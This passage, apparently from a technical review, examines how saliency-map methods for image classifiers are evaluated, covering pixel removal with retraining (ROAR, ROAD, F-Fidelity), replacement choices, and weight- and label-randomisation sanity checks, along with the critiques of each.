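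The new network was trained on images with mean-coloured pixels, so these pixels are no longer unusual. If its accuracy is still much lower than the original network's, the removed pixels probably held information that the remaining ones could not supply. Low accuracy is therefore a good result for the attribution method.

Hooker and colleagues ran the test on ImageNet, Food-101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (photographs of birds), comparing 18 methods of ranking pixels. They also ran the reverse test, which keeps the top-ranked pixels and replaces the others, but the methods' results on it barely differed. For the two tests, they made 540 altered datasets and trained five ResNet-50 networks on each, for a total of 2,700.

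Replacing a random 90% of the pixels reduced the original ImageNet network's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a network retrained on such images reached 63.53%. The altered images evidently still contained most of the information needed to classify them, and the original network could not use it in that form.

The methods included the plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that blocks negative signals as they pass back through the network. Hooker and colleagues also tested three ways of combining the maps of 15 noisy copies of an image. SmoothGrad averages the maps, SmoothGrad-Squared squares them before averaging, and VarGrad takes their variance. The two controls were the random order and a Sobel filter, which marks the edges in an image without using the network. The table gives the accuracy in per cent after removing 90% of the pixels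 and retraining.

| Ranking of the pixels | ImageNet | Food-101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.68 | 84.54 | 66.65 |
| Random order | 63.53 | 68.37 | 38.12 |
| Sobel edge filter | 65.94 | 69.58 | 44.33 |
| Plain gradient | 66.75 | 78.36 | 56.08 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 | 80.87 | 60.30 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 75.69 | 59.76 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, on gradients | 11.09 | 8.34 | 12.40 |
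| VarGrad, on gradients | 10.41 | 15.69 | 9.23 |

The plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random order. Hooker and colleagues write that this held for every fraction of pixels removed, but in their full results guided backpropagation is slightly ahead of random at 10% on all three datasets. SmoothGrad often did even worse. On Food-101, removing the 90% of pixels that SmoothGrad, applied to gradients, ranked highest left accuracy at 83.14%, almost as high as with no pixels removed. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than the random order.

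The signs of the attributions partly explain the poor results. A pixel that counts strongly against a class has a large negative attribution, so it ranks at the bottom even though the network used it. When Hooker and colleagues squared the attributions before ranking, the three basic methods did slightly better than random, so this experiment does not show that integrated gradients contain no information about the network. Squaring alone falls far short of explaining the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad.

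### What a retrained network can reveal

Retraining produces a different network from the one the map describes. The new network has the same design but different training images and weights, and it may classify images differently. DFKI notes in its catalogue that a retraining test measures how informative an explanation method's chosen features are on average, and does not directly assess the explanation of any one case.

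Hooker and colleagues defend retraining with an artificial dataset, but the example also illustrates the objection. Each case has 16 features, generated by

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}{10}, \qquad y = (z > 0)$$

The number $z$ determines the label $y$. The vector $\mathbf{a}$ is zero except in its first four entries, so only four of the 16 features depend on $z$. All 16 share the noise $\eta$, and each also has its own small noise from $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$. Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model and removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Without retraining, the accuracy fell quickly, as it would for a good ranking. With retraining, the accuracy did not fall until those 12 features, 75% of the total, had been removed. They conclude that the test evaluates a ranking correctly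 only if the model is retrained.

But the original model did use those 12 features. They contain the shared noise $\eta$, so a model fitted to all 16 can use them to estimate the noise and subtract it from the four informative features. Overwriting them spoils the subtraction, so the drop in accuracy reflects how this model works. A retrained model can learn another subtraction that needs only the four informative features. Retraining correctly identifies where the information in the data lies, but internal fidelity concerns how one particular model uses that information, which the test without retraining measured more accurately here.

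Redundant pixels cause a related problem. Suppose a network recognises dogs by the left ear alone, and a map correctly marks that ear. If the tester removes the left ear from every image, the retrained network will learn to use the right one. Its accuracy hardly changes, so the correct map gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, and remove several different fractions of the pixels, hoping to see accuracy drop suddenly once every copy of the information is gone. They also warn against using ROAR on models that ignore some of their features, such as a decision tree with a single split, unless the tester recomputes the ranking after each retraining.

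*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports retraining results on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories. When three methods, including integrated gradients, chose the pixels to remove, the retrained network's accuracy didn't fall until 70% of the pixels were gone. Removing the pixels chosen by Grad-CAM and several other methods did lower accuracy, so the information was not spread evenly over the image. These results still don't show which pixels the original network had been using.

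Retraining also takes a lot of computation. Jain and colleagues needed about 20 hours on four graphics processors to train one ResNet-50 on ImageNet. At that speed, training the 900 ImageNet networks in the ROAR experiments would take one such machine about two years. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) leaves out ImageNet because of the computation required, since comparing eight methods at five fractions with three runs each takes 120 trainings.

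### Blocks against scattered pixels

ROAR results can depend more on how the removed pixels are arranged than on which pixels they are. Song, Cha and Seo (*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, 2023) ran ROAR on bird photographs with two random rankings. One removed pixels scattered over the image, and the other a single random rectangle of the same total area. With half the image gone, the retrained networks scored 71% for the scattered pixels and 28% for the rectangle. With 90% gone, they scored 62% and 5%. Neither ranking contains any information about a network. Scattered pixels are easy to do without because their neighbours look much the same.

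This makes the winners of the ROAR comparison, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, look less impressive. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread widely over the image. The random control also removed scattered pixels. A random rectangle would have been a much harder baseline to beat, and without one it is unclear how much of the winners' margin came from finding the right pixels and how much from removing them in a block.

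Song and colleagues also smoothed existing maps with a Gaussian filter before running the test. This lowered the retrained accuracy, and so improved the score, in 76 of 81 comparisons. The filter uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the network. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* similarly reports that smoothing brought its own method's maps up to the level of Grad-CAM's. The smoothing results are weaker evidence against ROAR than the rectangles are, because averaging neighbouring values can cancel out noise in a map, which may really improve the ranking without adding information.

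### How the hole can give the class away

Rong, Leemann and colleagues found another fault in retraining (*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, 2022). Suppose a network classifies images by whether an object is on the left or the right. A faithful map marks the object, so the tester paints over the left side of some images and the right side of others. The retrained network can use the position of the paint to classify the image. Its accuracy stays high, so the faithful map gets a bad score.

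They describe the effect using mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask that shows which pixels the tester replaced, and $x'$ the altered image. Then

$$I(x'; C) = I(C; x' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x')$$

The left side limits the accuracy that a retrained network can reach. On the right, $I(C; x' \mid M)$ is the information in the surviving pixels, which is what the tester wants to measure, and $I(C; M)$ is the information in the shape of the mask. The last term is the information that the mask would add to the altered image. Filling the removed pixels with a flat colour makes the mask visible in the altered image, so the last term is zero and the left side includes all the information in the mask's shape.

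To measure the leak, Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone, with no pixel values. It reached almost 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. A random mask has no such shape, so it leaks no information about the class. This difference may partly explain why gradient methods did worse than a random order under ROAR, which also fills the removed pixels with a flat colour.

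Their remedy is to make the replaced pixels hard to spot. They assume that each missing pixel is a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with the four direct neighbours counting twice as much as the four diagonal ones:

$$x_p = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{q \in D_p} x_q + \frac{1}{12}\sum_{q \in E_p} x_q$$

Here $D_p$ is the set of direct neighbours of pixel $p$, and $E_p$ is the set of diagonal ones. If two neighbouring pixels are missing, each appears in the other's equation, so the method solves all the equations for an image together. Rong and colleagues then add a little random noise, because a network could learn to recognise exact averages. They call this noisy linear imputation. A network they trained to pick out the replaced pixels made almost no mistakes when the pixels were filled with a flat colour, and far more when they were filled by noisy linear imputation.

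The new replacement also makes the altered images closer to ordinary ones, so retraining may be unnecessary. To check, Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods with and without retraining and computed the rank correlation between the two rankings. When they removed the most important pixels first, the correlation was 0.15 with a flat colour and 0.84 with the new replacement. When they removed the least important first, it was 0.09 with a flat colour and 0.94 with the new replacement. They therefore dropped the retraining and named the resulting test ROAD (RemOve And Debias). Testing one attribution method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR.

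The new replacement also brought the two deletion orders closer to agreement. The correlation between their rankings of the eight methods was −0.01 with a flat colour and retraining, and 0.61 with noisy linear imputation. This is an improvement, but two versions of a test can agree and both be wrong. The test still favours blocks, for example. Song and colleagues found that smoothing the maps improved the ROAD score in 78 of 81 comparisons. A large missing block is also harder to disguise than scattered pixels, because averaging inwards from its border produces a smooth patch that looks much like blur.

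### Training on random masks

The leak arises because the attribution method chooses where the holes in ROAR's training images go. Holes in random places would get the network used to missing pixels without giving it information about the class. Brocki and Chung (2023), in *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks*, make such holes by setting random pixels and small random squares to zero in about half the batches of training images. They train the network only once, then explain and test that same network, which avoids the objection that the map and the test concern different models. Accuracy fell slightly, from 76.2% to 74.7% on ImageNet and from 83.5% to 81.5% on Food-101.

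Brocki and Chung score a map by the area between the curves for the two deletion orders, so a random order scores zero. On Food-101, training the network with random masks reversed the ranking of two methods. Integrated gradients scored 11.6 and SmoothGrad-Squared 31.2 on the normally trained network, but 67.7 and 31.3 on the network trained with masks.

The likely reason is that integrated gradients are signed and SmoothGrad-Squared maps are not. A signed map ranks the pixels that count against a class lowest. Removing those pixels first should raise the class score, and it did in the network trained with masks. In the ordinary network, the score fell from the first deletion, presumably because the damage from zeroing pixels outweighed the benefit of removing evidence against the class. Some of the difference between the networks may also come from the maps, which Brocki and Chung recomputed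 for the new network.

This does not necessarily contradict the ROAR experiments, where discarding the signs helped, because the two tests measure different things. A pixel that counts against "dog" is informative, so removing it should lower a retrained classifier's accuracy, but removing it should also raise the score for "dog". Which ranking does better, signed or unsigned, can therefore depend on whether the test records accuracy or a class score.

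Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, start from a network that already exists. They make a copy and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further, on images with up to a fraction $\beta$ of the pixels removed at random. They use this one copy to test every attribution method. The test must then never remove more than the copy has learned to handle. For an image with $n$ pixels, they take the $s$ that the map ranks highest and remove a random fraction $\alpha$ of those, where

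$$\alpha = \min\left(\alpha_0, \frac{\beta n}{s}\right)$$

Here $\alpha_0$ is the fraction the tester would like to remove. Suppose an image has 1,000 pixels, with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha_0 = 0.5$. If the map's top set has 100 pixels, the tester removes half of them, or 50. If it has 500, half would be 250, which is over the limit of 100, so the tester removes only 100, or a fifth.

To check the test, Zheng and colleagues took the maps of one attribution method and added noise at six levels, from none to 100%. They assumed that noisier maps are worse, so a good test should rank the six versions from cleanest to noisiest. The table shows how well four tests recovered this order on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, with important pixels removed first. A value of 1 means a perfect ranking and −1 a completely reversed one (the paper reports these values with the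 opposite sign).

| Test | SmoothGrad-Squared maps | Grad-CAM maps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary removal | 0.68 | −0.81 |
| ROAR | 0.66 | −0.99 |
| Random partial removal, no fine-tuning | 1.00 | −0.20 |
| F-Fidelity | 1.00 | 0.60 |

For Grad-CAM, ordinary removal and ROAR ranked the noisy maps above the clean ones. F-Fidelity got the order mostly right, and on a second dataset, Tiny ImageNet, it ordered both the Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad-Squared maps perfectly. Much of the gain comes from removing only a random part of the top-ranked pixels, since that alone was enough for the SmoothGrad-Squared maps. For Grad-CAM, the improvement depended on fine-tuning.

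ROAR favours noisy Grad-CAM maps here, which is odd because Song and colleagues found that it favours smooth ones. Leakage could explain the difference, since a clean Grad-CAM mask roughly outlines the object, and noise breaks up the outline so that the retrained network can no longer use it as a clue. The two biases act in opposite directions, and which is stronger may depend on the images and the method. The experiment is also limited because telling a clean map from a noisier version of the same map is easier than comparing two different methods, which is what most people want from these tests. The fine-tuned copy is also still a different network from the one being examined, although it is probably closer to it than one retrained from scratch.

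### Networks that can do without some patches

A vision transformer can process an image with some of its pixels actually removed. It cuts the image into patches and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that also records the patch's position. The later layers can take any number of tokens. This let Jain and colleagues remove patches by deleting their tokens, without having to choose a replacement value.

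A transformer trained on whole images has had no training on incomplete sets of tokens, so missing tokens could distort its predictions too. Jain and colleagues retrained a transformer and a ResNet-50 on images with half the patches removed at random. Retraining made the ResNet-50 much less likely to change its predictions when patches were missing. It had little effect on the transformer, which suggests that the transformer could already handle missing patches.

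They then repeated the test in which four rankings had looked alike on the ResNet-50. On the transformer, removing patches in the order given by its own LIME map changed its predictions fastest, and using the map of a transformer with the same design but a different random start came second. Following the ResNet-50's map or the random ranking changed few predictions. A test of internal fidelity should produce this pattern, because a map of one network should describe that network better than it describes another. The four rankings also gave different results on the ResNet-50 after it was trained with missing patches.

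Transformers are also less sensitive to ordinary replacement values. Blacking out patches disturbed the transformer less than the ResNet-50, but more than dropping the tokens did. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* reports that inpainting, blur and mean colour gave similar results on a transformer. Token dropping works only for transformers and removes whole patches, so it cannot test a map pixel by pixel.

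### Four ways to remove a patch from a breast scan

The choice of replacement can decide whether a method appears to work. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested saliency maps for a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as "no lesion", "benign" or "malignant". They removed patches in four ways. The first two replaced patches with "black" or "white", values ten standard deviations below or above the mean and outside the range of the test scans. The third used the lowest intensity in the scan. The fourth was attention masking, which blocks the patch inside the transformer and has the same effect as dropping its token.

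The table gives the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better. Gradient attention rollout and Grad-SAM combine gradients with the transformer's attention weights, which control how much each token draws on the others. HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM.

| Ranking of the patches | Black | White | Scan's minimum | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
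| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the best method beats the random order by only 0.009, and HiResCAM does slightly worse than random. A tester who used only black patches would conclude that one can learn little about the network from any of these maps. With attention masking, applied to the same maps and network, the best methods beat random by 0.176 and HiResCAM beats it by 0.095, well outside the margin of error.

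All the values in the black column are close to 0.35. If black patches made the network give the same output for every scan, its confidence averaged over the three classes would be exactly one third, so the network probably stopped responding to the rest of the scan after the first few deletions.

Poolpol and colleagues stress that the ranking of methods depends on the replacement. Their evidence is weaker for the top-ranked methods. Gradient attention rollout ranks first when the replacement is black, and Grad-CAM ranks first when it is white or the scan's minimum value, but the gaps are small and the confidence intervals overlap. The data support a firmer conclusion about whether a method beats the random order. The network was right on only 57% of the 116 test scans, so the pattern might differ for a more accurate network.

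The same experiments show that a fair comparison needs maps that explain the same thing. Grad-CAM explains the score for one class, while a plain map of attention weights is the same for every class. With attention masking, a map of the last layer's attention had a deletion area of 0.407, clearly worse than Grad-CAM's 0.336. Poolpol and colleagues then averaged the Grad-CAM maps over all three classes, using the absolute values of the gradients. The area rose to 0.475, worse than the attention map and not far from random. Much of Grad-CAM's advantage therefore seems to come from being specific to one class.

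## Randomising weights and labels to see whether the map changes

A randomisation test scrambles the network and leaves the image unchanged, whereas deletion, insertion and retraining tests all alter the image. The tester uses the same method and image to make one saliency map from the trained network and another from the scrambled one, then measures how similar the maps are. If they are nearly identical, the map reveals little about what the network learned. The test needs no replacement value, so it avoids the problems with black patches and blur, although a scrambled network is at least as unnatural as an image with parts removed.

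### Scrambling the weights or the labels

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two such tests. The weight test replaces trained weights with small random numbers. In its cascading form, the tester starts with the top layer, which produces the class scores, and works down until no trained weights are left, making a new map at each step. The tester can also randomise one layer at a time and leave the others trained, to see which layers a map depends on.

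The label test shuffles the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 may be labelled 7, and trains a new network of the same design on them. There is no longer any relationship between pictures and labels, so the network can only memorise. Adebayo and colleagues trained such networks until they got over 95% of the training images right; on new images they did no better than guessing. If an explanation of a CT scan stayed the same after someone had shuffled the diagnoses, it could not have explained how the scan relates to the diagnosis. (Some tests for tabular classifiers also use shuffled labels, as a floor for the scores.)

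They ran the weight test on Inception v3, an ImageNet network that they scrambled in 17 steps. They ran both tests on a small convolutional network and a small fully connected one, trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and on Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothes). They measured the similarity of two maps in four ways:

- Rank correlation compares the order in which the maps rank the pixels. Unrelated maps score around 0.
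- Rank correlation of absolute values does the same but ignores whether a pixel counts for or against the class.
- The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of the two maps, patch by patch.
- The last measure is the correlation between histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which record the directions of the edges in each part of a map.

They used SSIM and HOG only on ImageNet maps. To calibrate the measures, they compared real maps with random noise, and all four came out close to zero.

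### Which methods passed

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result, as did gradient × input, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value.

| Method | After scrambling the weights | After training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
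| Plain gradient | Map changes | Map changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Integrated gradients, gradient × input | Signs change, but the object's outline remains | Signs change, but the object's outline remains |
| Guided backpropagation | Map hardly changes | Map changes, but still covers most of the digit |

For integrated gradients and gradient × input on Inception v3, the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The other three measures stayed high, and a person could still make out the bird in the map after several more steps of randomisation.

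Whether Grad-CAM passes also depends on the measure. Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM have the highest SSIM scores on Inception v3, so by that measure Grad-CAM's maps changed as little as those of the two methods that failed. This may be because Grad-CAM maps are coarse and smooth.

Guided backpropagation also failed on a medical task. Adebayo and colleagues took a network that estimates a child's age from a bone X-ray and made guided backpropagation maps of the trained network and of one with completely random weights. The two maps were virtually indistinguishable. A doctor would see a crisp picture of the bones in either map and might well find it convincing.

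### Why an untrained network can produce a good-looking map

An edge detector, like the Sobel filter in the ROAR experiments, needs no network or training data, but its output looks much like some saliency maps. Adebayo and colleagues found that guided backpropagation and its variants, whose maps most resembled an edge detector's, were also the least sensitive to randomisation.

They show how edges can get into a map with a network that has a single 3 by 3 filter $w$. It slides the filter over the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at pixel $(i, j)$ is

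$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\, w_{km}$$

where $a$ is 1 at positions where the filter's result is positive and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform part of the image, the filter gives the same result everywhere, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At an edge, some of the nine values of $a$ switch on or off and the gradient changes. The edge therefore appears in the map even if the filter is random.

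One objection to the test is that a map that stays the same after randomisation may correctly describe the network's design, which affects how the network processes images even before training. Adebayo and colleagues accept this, but reply that such a map is useful only for questions that the design alone can answer. It would not help explain, for example, why a trained network confuses wolves with huskies.

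### What a failure and a pass establish

When a method fails, its maps of those images depend little on what the network learned, so they can't reveal a fault that the network picked up in training. When a method passes, its maps depend on the weights, but not necessarily in the right way. For example, if all the signs in a perfectly faithful map are reversed, the new map changes just as much when the weights are scrambled, so it also passes. But it ranks the pixels backwards and would get the worst possible area in a deletion test. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a systematic review, calls sensitivity to the weights a necessary but not sufficient condition for a correct explanation. Sarpong and Commey add that a method can pass both tests and still be uninformative for the task at hand.

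Methods can also be altered to pass the checks. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) uses the gradients of all the class scores, not just one, and sets pixels to zero if they seem irrelevant to the chosen class. Gradient × input and LRP pass with this change. The researchers say only that the change "possibly" improves the maps.

### Signs and black pixels

An earlier workshop paper by Adebayo and colleagues, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), had made the stronger claim that random networks produce explanations similar to those of trained ones, both visually and quantitatively. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied in *A Note about*, defending their own method, integrated gradients. They traced the MNIST result to two choices in the analysis.

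One was to include the black pixels, which make up nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image. With a black baseline, these pixels always get zero credit, and the shared zeros inflate the rank correlation. Suppose an image has ten pixels, eight of them black. One network's map gives the other two pixels 3 and 1, and another network's map gives them 1 and 3. The maps rank those two pixels in opposite order, but their rank correlation over all ten is 0.98.

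The other choice was to take absolute values, which changes the rank correlation between a map and its exact opposite from −1 to 1.

Sundararajan and Taly repeated the cascading test on 50 digits. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to 0 as they scrambled the network. When they took absolute values and left out the black pixels, it dropped sharply after the first step and levelled off around 0.4. They attribute the 0.4 to the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ in the formula for integrated gradients. With a black baseline, this factor is the pixel's brightness, so the map of a random network is roughly the image multiplied by random numbers. Two maps made that way had an average correlation of 0.424, even though neither contained anything learned.

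Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) also conclude, in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, that multiplying by the input carries the input's structure into the map, so the maps look similar whatever the weights. They add that the conclusions about images do not transfer directly to text.

Adebayo and colleagues answered in the longer paper by reporting rank correlations both with and without signs. The signed correlations largely support Sundararajan and Taly, since integrated gradients responds to the weights. But people look at pictures, and the bird is still visible in the usual picture after the weights are randomised. Sundararajan and Taly agree that visualisation needs more work, and they do not claim to have shown that the method is trustworthy. The practical lesson for testers is to compare the maps in the form people will use.

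### The choice of task

An MNIST image contains only a digit, so the outputs of a trained network and a random one can depend only on that digit, and faithful maps for both networks might highlight it. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that similar maps are then no evidence against the saliency method, and that ImageNet photographs, which often show one centred object, may have the same problem.

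They describe the problem in causal terms. The task determines both which images the tester uses and what the trained network learns, so it confounds the comparison. To measure the effect of training on the map $S$ of an image $x$, one should consider every task the image could belong to:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

Here $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$ and $M'$ is a random network of the same design. The original test in effect covers only the ordinary task for each collection.

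Yona and Greenfeld then designed tasks in which a trained network should rely on only part of the image. In one, they chose half of the digits at random, deleted the bottom half of each, and had the network detect which digits were incomplete. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle next to some digits and trained one network to classify the digit and another to identify the change. They also pasted together pairs of small ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, where only one picture determined the label. On all three tasks, guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for the trained and random networks. For the espresso and baboon, the trained network's map covered the espresso, while the random network's map covered both pictures.

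This shows that guided backpropagation is at least partly sensitive to training. On ordinary photographs, however, a user still couldn't tell a trained network's map from an untrained one's. The evidence also consists of example maps that the reader compares by eye. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the corrected test may be too weak to separate existing methods, since both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient pass it.

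The result of the weight test also depends on the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) ran the test on three networks that find and label objects in photographs. They scored the change in the maps by eye, with a maximum score of 7, on six criteria such as whether the scrambled network's map looks like the output of an edge detector.

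| Network | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD512 | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

Guided backpropagation does well on EfficientDet-D0 because it is the same as the plain gradient there. The two methods differ only at ReLU functions, and this network has none. On Faster R-CNN, randomising the weights produced a checkerboard pattern in the maps, which raised the SSIM even though the pattern had shifted. The scores are subjective and come from only 15 images, but they are a good reason not to pass or fail a method based on one network.

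### Trained layers under random ones

In the cascading test, the lower layers stay trained until the end. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argue that a faithful map should therefore change only so much. They split the network into a trained lower part $\phi$ and a random upper part $g$ with weights $\theta_R$:

$$f(x, \theta_R) = g(\phi(x), \theta_R)$$

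If a network's lower layers don't respond to a pixel, the upper layers can't use it, so a faithful map must assign that pixel little importance before and after the upper layers' weights are randomised. In one example, the surface of a lake stays unimportant when all the weights above layer 12 of a VGG-16 network are random.

Strong signals also tend to remain dominant after passing through random weights. Suppose a random neuron receives two equally large groups of inputs, and every input in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. If the larger inputs make a positive contribution, the formula that Binder and colleagues derive gives the smaller ones only about a 3% chance of exceeding it. Regions that strongly activate the last trained layer will therefore usually dominate the map, whatever random weights lie above it.

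Skip connections preserve even more because they copy a layer's input past the layer, so scrambling the layer changes only part of what reaches the next one. When Binder and colleagues scrambled a single layer of a ResNet-34, its 1,000 class scores were still clearly correlated with the original ones. The network had barely changed, so a faithful map should not have changed much either.

These arguments explain why maps of partly scrambled networks look alike, but not the X-ray result, where every weight was random. The obvious remedy for partial scrambling is to scramble all the layers at once, or to start from the bottom layer.

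### Why noise does well

The other weakness that Binder and colleagues found is in the similarity measures. SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps in a patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C_2$ is a small constant. If both maps are independent noise, the covariance is zero on average and so the factor is close to zero. This is the best possible result in a test that rewards dissimilar maps, although a random map contains no information about either network. The same property made the calibration by Adebayo and colleagues look reassuring, since random noise got a similarity near zero there too.

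The gradients of deep networks look much like noise, so gradient methods have an advantage on the randomisation test whether or not they are faithful. This could help to explain why two tests disagreed in a study by Binder and colleagues, which used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better than the gradient methods when the researchers blurred the top-ranked regions, but guided backpropagation did worse than them when the researchers randomised the networks' weights from the top layer down. Several of the researchers had helped to develop LRP, which also does poorly on the randomisation test, but the argument about SSIM applies to any method.

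Binder and colleagues still accept that changing the weights should change the map. They recommend using the test only to check whether a map responds to randomisation at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

### Two repaired versions

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to make the scores more usable. Their Smooth MPRT (MPRT stands for model parameter randomisation test) removes noise before comparing the maps. The tester adds slight noise to the image $N$ times, makes a map of each copy for both networks, and compares the averages:

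$$q = \rho\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i,\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{e}_i\right)$$

Here $\rho$ is a similarity measure such as SSIM, $e_i$ is the trained network's map of copy $i$, and $\hat{e}_i$ is the scrambled network's. They recommend using 50 copies and scrambling the layers from the bottom up. Smoothing made the gradient methods' scores clearly worse but hardly affected guided backpropagation's. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so noise seems to account for a small part of the differences. Smoothing can also hide a real fault, because anyone using a noisy map has to work with the noise.

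Their Efficient MPRT does not compare the two maps directly. It measures how much more complex the map becomes when all the weights are random:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}, \qquad \xi(e) = -\sum_{i=1}^{B} p_i \log p_i$$

To compute the complexity $\xi$, the tester sorts the attributions into $B$ bins by value, and $p_i$ is the share of pixels in bin $i$. Suppose a trained network's map has ten pixels, nine with the value 0 and one with the value 1. Its complexity is 0.325. If the scrambled network's map spreads the ten pixels evenly over five bins, its complexity is 1.609 and the score is about 3.95, which is a clear pass.

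However, the measure ignores where the pixels are. If the single bright pixel moves to the other side of the image, the complexity stays the same and the score is 0, although the map has changed completely. A map that is already noisy also cannot become much more complex. Unlike the original test, the score therefore depends on an assumption about what a random network's map should look like.

Efficient MPRT ranked guided backpropagation above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, whereas the original test ranked it below both. Hedström and colleagues also included a random map as a control, which scored lower under the new test than under the old one, as it should. In some settings, though, it still scored slightly higher than Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP.

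They then checked how reliable the three tests were. A reliable test should give stable scores when the image or network changes slightly, and different scores when either changes drastically. Efficient MPRT did best in nine of 16 settings and Smooth MPRT in the other seven. The original test never came first, but many of the margins were within the error. No test scored above 0.74 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

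Hedström and colleagues report that every method they tested changed to some degree under randomisation, so all of them pass the yes-or-no version of the test. Adebayo and colleagues had found that guided backpropagation failed it. The two groups probably disagree partly because nobody has settled how much change counts as a pass.

### Recent uses and revisions

Researchers still routinely run the weight test on new explanation methods, but they differ in which layers they scramble. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) scrambles only the last three layers of VGG-16, and maps from a new version of LRP keep a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the original maps. The paper mentions the objections to top-down randomisation and treats the result as a supplementary check. Scrambling all the layers would show whether these maps depend on the learned weights at all. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) shows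 the whole cascade for a photograph of a sea lion. The animal's shape disappears from the map before the edges do, which is consistent with the lower layers staying trained longest. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) avoids relying on one order by scrambling from the top, from the bottom and one layer at a time.

Full randomisation is now common too. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) uses it to check maps that look like the output of an edge detector. On 100 ImageNet photographs, these maps had a correlation of 0.28 with the maps of a completely random network, and the highlighted regions overlapped by only 4%. The maps therefore depend on training.

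*Playing the network backward* (2026) also uses full randomisation, but leaves out SSIM because of the objections by Binder and colleagues. The output of the fully random ResNet-50 no longer depended on which patches were visible, so LIME and SHAP gave every patch the same value. The researchers counted these flat maps as having zero similarity to the originals, so both methods pass. The flat maps are correct for that network, but the test is fairly easy because it only requires the methods to distinguish a trained network from one that ignores the image.

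The choice of similarity measure can still change whether a map passes the test. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tests the built-in saliency map of a vision transformer. After full randomisation, the cosine similarity between the old and new maps was 0.963, which looks like a failure, but the rank correlation was negative and the overlap between the top 10% of patches was 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity is misleading for smooth maps with only positive values. For example, the maps (1.0, 1.1, 1.2) and (1.2, 1.1, 1.0) rank their three patches in opposite orders, but their cosine similarity is 0.99.

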